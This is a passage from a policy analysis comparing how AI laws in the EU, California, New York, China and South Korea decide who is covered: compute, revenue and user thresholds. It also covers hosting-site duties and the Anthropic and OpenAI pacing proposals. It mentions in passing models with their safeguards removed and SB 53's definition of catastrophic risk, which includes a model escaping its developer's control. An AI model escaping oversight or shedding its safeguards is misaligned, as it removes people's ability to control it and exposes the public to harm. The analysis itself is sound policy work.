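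Sites that host models remove or restrict some of them. In 2022 Hugging Face blocked downloads of GPT-4chan, which its maker had trained on posts from the forum 4chan. That model was easy to find because its name made clear what it was, but a model without safeguards may have an innocuous name. Tse and colleagues also note that restrictions in the original licence often disappear when someone uploads a modified copy. Researchers can sometimes trace a copy to the original model, but a determined uploader can prevent this.

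Automatic testing would help, but it would also flag harmless models. Suppose a site hosts 10,000 modified models, of which 100 are dangerous, and its test catches 95% of the dangerous ones and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The test would flag 293 models, and 198 of them would be harmless. Staff would have to review each flagged model or remove a good deal of legitimate work.

The AI Act requires little of sites that host open-weight models, because a site that offers a file under the developer's name does not fit the Act's definition of a provider. The Digital Services Act does require hosting services to let people report illegal content, and a site that knowingly leaves such content up can lose its protection from liability. But sites do not have to search for illegal content, and a general-purpose model without safeguards is not necessarily illegal. A narrower duty to act on reports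 about models whose makers advertise that they removed the safeguards would cost sites fairly little. Copies would still circulate elsewhere, but fewer casual users would come across them.

### What cloud companies can do

A cloud company that runs an open model and sells access to it can read and refuse requests. If the company only rents out processors, it knows who is paying and how much computing they use, but not what the model is doing. Reading customers' data would take away the privacy that led some of them to choose an open model.

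Tse and colleagues argue that identity checks and monitoring have to move to hosting platforms and to the companies that deploy models, because the developer no longer controls access to the model. This seems right for companies that run models and sell the outputs. One firm's filter can protect the public from misuse by thousands of customers, so filtering there is an efficient way to prevent harm. Companies that rent out processors could reasonably verify large customers' identities and investigate reports of abuse, but not much more.

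These cloud checks work best while a model is new. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a home computer matched the best models' general performance within a year. If an open model matches a given closed model after about five months, and one that runs on a home computer matches it after twelve, cloud checks are useful for the seven months or so in between. Attackers with their own hardware, or with a host in a country that requires no checks, can avoid them from the start.

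Hosts would also need information that the Act may not entitle them to. It is unclear whether a company that only runs the weights for others is among the downstream companies that must receive the developer's documentation. The cloud company serving most of a model's users could have to work out for itself which requests the model should never answer without its safeguards, even if the developer already knew this from its own tests.

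## Who is covered in the United States, China and South Korea

California and New York also use training compute to decide which developers must guard against disasters. Their threshold is 10^26 operations, ten times the AI Act's, and most of the duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. The number of users doesn't affect who is covered by either law, but it does under another California law, China's rules on AI companions and part of South Korea's AI law.

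### Compute and revenue in California

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) defines a frontier developer as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 operations. A frontier developer counts as large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The AI Act presumes that the model in the earlier example, with 500 billion parameters and 10 trillion training tokens, poses systemic risk. SB 53 would cover that model only if it were trained on more than about 33 trillion tokens.

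Every frontier developer must publish basic facts about each new model at release, including its intended uses. It must report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert a suitable authority within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. It must not mislead the public about catastrophic risk or retaliate against safety staff who report a serious danger.

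A large frontier developer must also write, publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks. With each new model, it must summarise its risk assessments and state how much outside evaluators were involved. An earlier draft, analysed by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, would also have required audits from 2030.

The state's attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million per violation, but the penalty clause covers only large developers. A company with $400 million in revenue could train a model with 3 × 10^26 operations and fail to report an incident without risking this fine.

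SB 53 defines catastrophic risk narrowly. A single incident must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or destroy more than $1 billion in property. The model must also have given expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaped the control of its developer or user. This definition leaves out most harm that accumulates through mass use, such as 20,000 separate frauds of $100,000 each, even though they would total $2 billion.

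The definition also contains a form of the marginal-risk test. It excludes information that people could find in much the same form elsewhere, such as in a textbook, but another general-purpose model does not count as a source.

App makers, cloud hosts and platforms have no duties under SB 53 unless they are also frontier developers. Someone who removes the safeguards from another company's model probably has no duties either, because the definition of a frontier developer seems to depend on how much computing power that person used.

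### The objection that smaller models can be dangerous

SB 53 followed SB 1047, a bill that California's legislature passed in 2024 but that never became law. SB 1047 covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations at a computing cost of at least $100 million. According to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), the bill would have required developers to submit safety plans and take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or more than $500 million in damage. The attorney general could have sued careless developers for damages.

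Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he argued that covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting.

Newsom was right that the bill would have missed some capable small models. Ball and Ramakrishnan point out that o1-mini, which OpenAI had released that same month, outperformed many frontier models in mathematics and coding but almost certainly fell below the bill's threshold. But the veto left small models no better regulated than the bill would have, so his objection is a stronger reason to add rules for small models than to have none for large ones.

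Newsom then turned to a group of experts, who published *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* in June 2025. They compared thresholds based on the developer, the cost of training, the model's tested abilities and its impact after release. They considered compute the most attractive measure of cost, but thought that for most purposes lawmakers should combine it with other measures. Downstream impact, such as the number of people who use a model, can identify a model that was cheap to train but whose failure would affect millions, though nobody can measure it before release. The experts were sceptical of measures of company size, such as the number of employees, because these have little to do with AI.

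Who is covered depends on how lawmakers combine thresholds as well as which ones they choose. Each added threshold exempts more companies if a developer must meet all of them, but covers more if meeting any one is enough. SB 53's heaviest duties apply only to developers with both high compute and high revenue. They don't apply to a start-up that trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations before it has sold anything, or to a popular chatbot built on a small model. To cover the chatbot, California would have needed a threshold based on user numbers that applied regardless of compute.

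MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* links SB 53 to the report's emphasis on transparency and reporting. The legislature acknowledged Newsom's objection about smaller models but postponed dealing with it. SB 53's findings state that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in future, and that the state may then need more legislation. From 2027, California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year and recommend changes.

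The department must consider how early and how easily a developer can tell whether the law covers it, and whether outsiders can check. Compute and revenue meet these criteria better than user numbers, which developers cannot know in advance. The department cannot change the definitions itself. The Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank, contrasts this with the AI Act, under which the European Commission can amend the thresholds.

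### New York's version

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. She signed amendments to it on 27 March 2026. As first passed, the Act covered models that took more than 10^26 operations and over $100 million in computing costs to train, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. Lawmakers agreed to replace the cost test with California's $500 million revenue test, according to National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026).

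The cost test and the revenue test exempt different companies. As computing gets cheaper, a training run of 10^26 operations will eventually cost less than $100 million, and the original law would then not have covered it. The revenue test does not depend on the price of computing, but it exempts a start-up with little revenue even if investors have given it billions of dollars to spend on training.

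Davis Polk explains that New York's amended RAISE Act, like California's law, has two levels of duties, with the more demanding level for large frontier developers. The act applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*), so it also covers California developers whose models are deployed or operated in New York. New York will give developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, while California usually gives them 15 days.

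The more important difference may be that a New York regulator will be able to fill in the law's details. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) reports that the state's Department of Financial Services will have broad power to make and enforce rules, so it could specify what a safety framework must contain without waiting for the legislature. The department already supervises banks and insurers, so it has experience of overseeing companies continuously, but much less of testing AI models.

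### Federal attempts to override the states

SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts it, that is, where Congress has overridden state law on the subject. In December 2025 President Trump issued an executive order calling for a single national policy on AI. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, so the administration has turned to the courts and Congress. Jung (2026) argues in *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption* that overriding state laws will take a bipartisan compromise, even with all three branches of the federal government involved.

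In a memo of 9 January, the attorney general announced a team to pursue the first route (Department of Justice's *Artificial Intelligence Litigation Task Force* (2026)). In April the Department of Justice joined xAI's lawsuit against Colorado's AI law, the only state law that the order singled out (Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026)). Colorado's law concerns discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, so a ruling on it might not settle whether states can regulate catastrophic risk.

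In June, US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released a draft of the Great American AI Act. The draft would have overridden state AI laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's rules for frontier models closely followed those of California, New York and Illinois. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called it the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but thought it would do more harm than good because it preempted state laws so broadly.

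The sponsors narrowed the preemption and introduced a bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. Its requirements depend on the developer's size (Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026)). The largest developers would have to undergo independent audits, which SB 53 does not require, and report serious incidents to a new official in the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill gives whistleblowers no way to report violations. If the bill also displaced SB 53's whistleblower protections, safety staff would have less protection than they do now.

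A Senate draft from September would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the federal government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of these proposals had become law by early December. Democrats will control both chambers of Congress from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, think this could bring a federal standard without ending the patchwork of state laws.

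The scope of any federal preemption will determine which state duties survive. If Congress overrode only state rules on catastrophic risk, SB 53 and the RAISE Act would lose most of their force, but California's rules on labelling AI images would remain. A ban on all state AI laws could remove the labelling rules too, even if the federal law did not mention labels.

### Counting users in California

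The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024) has applied since 2 August 2026. It covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in the state and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. These visitors or users need not be in California, so a system popular in Europe could qualify with only a few thousand Californian users.

The company must offer a free tool for checking whether its system made or altered an image, video or audio recording, as CalMatters explains. It must also provide for visible labels and put hidden ones in the content (Mayer Brown, 2025). These duties do not cover text, so the lawyer's faulty summary from the earlier example would not need a label, however many people used the model that wrote it.

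A user count suits this law better than a compute threshold would, because a small image model can produce a convincing fake, and the number of fakes depends mainly on how many people use the model and how often. But a user count, like the measure of reach that Röttger and colleagues propose, leaves out people who only see the output, and a fake is likely to deceive them rather than the model's users.

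From January 2027, amendments will extend the duties to companies that distribute the images. The *California AI Transparency Act* defines a large online platform as a social media, file-sharing or mass-messaging service, or a search engine, with more than two million unique monthly users, compared with 45 million under the Digital Services Act. Platforms covered by the California act must detect data about a file's origin and let users inspect it, according to LexBlog.

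Sites that offer generative systems for download, regardless of how many people use them, will also have a duty not to knowingly offer a system that fails to add the required labels. This is a more specific duty than EU law gives to hosts of open-weight models. A host can meet it fairly easily by testing a system's output for labels, without having to decide whether the model is dangerous.

The labels help only if nobody removes them. TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* notes that a common industry standard makes tampering detectable but does not stop people from deleting the data. Violations cost $5,000 each, and for most covered companies each day counts as a separate violation, so a company that ignored one duty for a year would owe about $1.8 million.

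### China's rules for public services

China regulates generative AI mainly through the company that offers it to the public. Its interim measures on generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, exclude models that a company develops or uses without offering them to the public in mainland China. The measures would therefore cover a chatbot with 5,000 public users but not a frontier model used only for internal research. A company that offers its model through an API also counts as a provider.

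Providers are responsible for the content their services generate. They must obtain training data lawfully, protect users' personal information and label synthetic images and video. If they find illegal content, they must stop generating it, correct the model (for example, by training it further) and report the matter to the authorities.

In China, a service must undergo a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the authorities if it has "public opinion attributes" or the capacity for social mobilisation, meaning that it could influence what people think or lead them to act together. The rule sets no minimum number of users, which gives regulators a lot of discretion. It can cover slow influence on public opinion, which SB 53 leaves out. But the same measures require content to uphold "core socialist values" and forbid content that undermines state power, so they protect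 the state from criticism at least as much as they protect citizens from manipulation. A chatbot that criticised the government accurately could violate them.

China does use numerical thresholds in its rules for AI companions, which are chatbots that imitate a human personality and form an emotional relationship with the user. Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence authority governance* records that regulators adopted the rules on 10 April 2026 and that they took effect on 15 July. The Cyberspace Administration of China issued them with four other departments, partly out of concern about emotional dependence, according to Fudan University's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026).

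Under the final rules, as Latham & Watkins describe them, a provider must assess the safety of a companion service and report to the provincial authorities before launch, and again when the service reaches one million registered users or 100,000 monthly active users. An app with only 300,000 registered users would therefore have to repeat the assessment if a third of them used it in a month.

A hundred thousand people are about 0.007% of China's population, whereas the Digital Services Act's threshold is about 10% of the EU's. The low threshold is easier to justify because it triggers only an assessment and applies only to services whose danger comes from long, personal conversations. According to Mayer Brown (2026), the draft also required the assessment to examine how long people used the service, their ages and the ability of staff to take over a conversation. Time spent is a useful addition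 to a head count because ten thousand people who talk to a companion for three hours a day may be at greater risk of dependence than a million who try it once.

### South Korea's separate tests

South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It divides the companies it covers into those that develop AI and those that build products or services with it (IAPP's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*). Its safety duties apply to AI systems trained with at least 10^26 operations. The companies responsible must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, and have a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents.

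A system above the 10^26 compute threshold is covered only if it also uses the most advanced technology and is capable of broad, serious effects on people's lives, safety or basic rights. A developer whose system exceeds the threshold could therefore argue that it does not qualify. When the Act took effect, the government believed that no model in Korea or abroad met the criteria, according to Asia News Network's *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world*. The narrow rule limits the burden on companies, but if no system qualifies, the government receives no information from the assessments.

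A different test determines which foreign companies must appoint a representative in South Korea. The International Trade Administration, a US government agency, explains that one is enough:

- total revenue of 1 trillion won (about $662 million) in the previous year
- revenue from AI services of 10 billion won (about $6.6 million) in the previous year
- an average of one million daily users in South Korea over the last three months of the year

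A company may also need a representative if it has been fined for ignoring a government order. The representative answers official inquiries and handles safety reports, according to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). This gives the authorities a contact but does not by itself oblige the company to assess its model. The user test can cover a free app that millions of Koreans use but that earns little. However, the test counts daily users, so an app that 20 million people each opened once a month would average only about 670,000 a day and would not meet it.

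The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), or 0.003% of revenue for a company that barely meets the first test. Yoo (2026) reports that the government promised a grace period of at least a year before investigations and fines. The science ministry can also order a company to suspend a service that threatens safety, which would hurt a large company much more than a fine.

### The triggers side by side

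| Law | What it measures | Number | Who is bound | Harms targeted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Training compute; yearly revenue for the heavier duties | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million | Developers | Disasters that injure more than 50 people or cost more than $1 billion |
| New York, RAISE Act (from January 2027) | Training compute; yearly revenue for the heavier duties | More than 10^26 operations; more than $500 million | Developers | Catastrophic risks, largely as in California |
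| California, AI Transparency Act | Monthly visitors or users of a generative system | More than 1 million | Whoever produces the system | Deceptive images, video and audio |
| California, platform duties (from January 2027) | Unique monthly users | More than 2 million | Social media, file-sharing and mass-messaging services, search engines | Deceptive images, video and audio |
| California, host duties (from January 2027) | Offering generative systems for download | None | Hosting sites | Deceptive images, video and audio |
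| China, generative AI measures | Ability to influence opinion or mobilise people | None | Providers of public services | Illegal content and threats to political and social order |
| China, AI companions | Registered users; monthly active users | 1 million; 100,000 (also before launch) | Providers of companions | Emotional dependence, security failures |
| South Korea, safety duties | Training compute, with other criteria | At least 10^26 operations | AI companies | Serious harm to life, safety and basic rights |
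| South Korea, local representative | Total revenue; AI revenue; daily users | 1 trillion won; 10 billion won; 1 million | Foreign AI companies without a Korean address | None directly; gives regulators a contact |

The old chatbot from the earlier example, with 50 million users and a model trained on 3 × 10^24 operations, would fall below all three compute thresholds. California's user test would cover it if it also generated images, but the company would then have to label the images, not correct the chatbot's slanted answers about elections. China's measures could require an assessment because of those answers, but the officials reviewing it might object to answers that aren't slanted instead.

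### Regulating companies instead of models

Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should apply to large developers as companies. Their sample rule covers any company that spent more than $1 billion on advanced AI research and development in the previous year, or plans to in the current one. A covered company would have to manage the risks of its work as a whole, including projects that involve no single dangerous model.

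CSET's *Regulating the AI Frontier* sets out the case for thresholds based on training compute. For a given type of model, more training compute usually means greater capability, regulators can measure compute fairly easily, and small developers rarely use enough to reach a threshold. But Caputo (2025) sees growing evidence that developers no longer rely mainly on ever larger pretraining, the first and traditionally most expensive stage of training. They also use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers, and give models more computing power to work through a problem after release. A threshold based on training compute doesn't count the computing power used after release.

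Compute is also hard to count. Suppose a developer uses 4 × 10^25 operations on a training run that fails, then 8 × 10^25 on one that succeeds. SB 53 applies if both runs count, because the total is 1.2 × 10^26, but not if only the successful run counts. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask similar questions about generating training data and about models that keep learning after release. Two states could answer differently, so the same model might be covered in one but not the other.

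Some dangers also come from the company rather than a model. An employee might sabotage a safety system, or a foreign government might steal a training method and use it to build its own model. Two models can also be dangerous together even if neither is dangerous alone. In one of Ball and Ramakrishnan's examples, a highly capable agent lacks secret information about biological weapons, but the same developer has a weaker model that contains it.

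A law that covers companies also doesn't have to define what counts as a new model, which is difficult when developers constantly update and combine existing ones. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that a developer report regularly on any dangerous abilities it has found, and separately before a major decision. They compare this to banking, where regulators supervise a bank continuously because a mistake inside it can make a safe product risky overnight. A pill, by contrast, rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory.

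A developer could try to stay below $1 billion by splitting its spending among several subsidiaries. Courts and regulators already deal with such schemes in corporate and banking law, and SB 53 counts the revenue of affiliates together. An attempt would also be easy to notice because there are so few companies at the frontier.

A more serious objection is that dangerous abilities may spread to companies that spend much less. Ball and Ramakrishnan admit that they have no very good answer for AI systems behind the frontier. Since they wrote in 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute has measured open-weight models only four to seven months behind closed ones in hacking. A small team that removes the safeguards from such a model would fall far below the spending threshold. So would a company with a cheap, popular chatbot, even though Ball and Ramakrishnan compare the systemic risks of widely used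 AI systems to those of large banks.

Their argument therefore supports specific duties for large developers better than it supports exempting all other developers. They also consider a hybrid in which the law covers a whole company once it trains one model above a compute threshold. SB 53 comes close to this, because compute triggers it but some of its duties, such as internal governance and whistleblower protection, concern how the company operates.

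The Center for Data Innovation prefers a federal definition based on the capabilities that make models risky, which the government's testing centre, CAISI, would develop and update. This would match the law to the danger more closely than a definition based on compute or spending. But Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous capabilities if finding them brings regulation. The government could reduce that problem by running the tests itself, as long as it had access to models before release.

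Another proposal is a self-regulatory organisation, a body run partly by the industry whose rules have legal force. The usual model is FINRA, which oversees American securities firms. Lawfare reports that the federal government is considering such a body. Under the design in Lawfare, every frontier developer would have to follow the body's rules but could appeal to a supervising agency and then to the courts. The Cato Institute also thinks existing government institutions are poorly equipped to evaluate frontier risks. An industry body could recruit experts more easily, but they would often be judging their former or future employers.

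### Proposals from Anthropic and OpenAI

In late 2026 the leaders of Anthropic and OpenAI proposed limits that would apply well before a model has users. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, outlined legislation that would require frontier developers to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside the company. The government could stop a risky training run. A developer with a much stronger new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using it to help build the next one.

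Amodei's plan places the duty on the developer but gives the government the final decision on some training. SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it manages the risks of using its models internally, whereas this plan could prevent that use for two or three months. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning established companies would shape the rules to their own advantage. That would be a real danger if the rules also covered small competitors, which could not afford evaluators or long delays. The objection is less convincing for a waiting period that applies only to the most advanced models, since the companies with those models would lose the most time.

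On 30 November Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability (The Next Web, *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, 2026). The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing one. The duty would again fall on developers, but under an agreement among themselves, so any company that refused to join would be free to continue.

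OpenAI's suggested measure is perplexity, which is lower when a model is better at predicting text. If the model gives probability p₁ to the first word that actually appears, p₂ to the second and so on for n words, then:

> Perplexity = (1 / (p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ))^(1/n)

A model that always gave the correct next word a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, as if it were choosing at random among eight words. At a probability of one in four, its perplexity would be 4. (In practice, developers use tokens instead of words.) Perplexity measures something the model can do, so a better training method would lower it even if the amount of compute stayed the same.

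Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that perplexity misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to manipulate. He also argued that limiting perplexity would push developers towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much better at hacking or research without making it better at predicting ordinary text. A developer could therefore stay within the limit while its models became far more dangerous.
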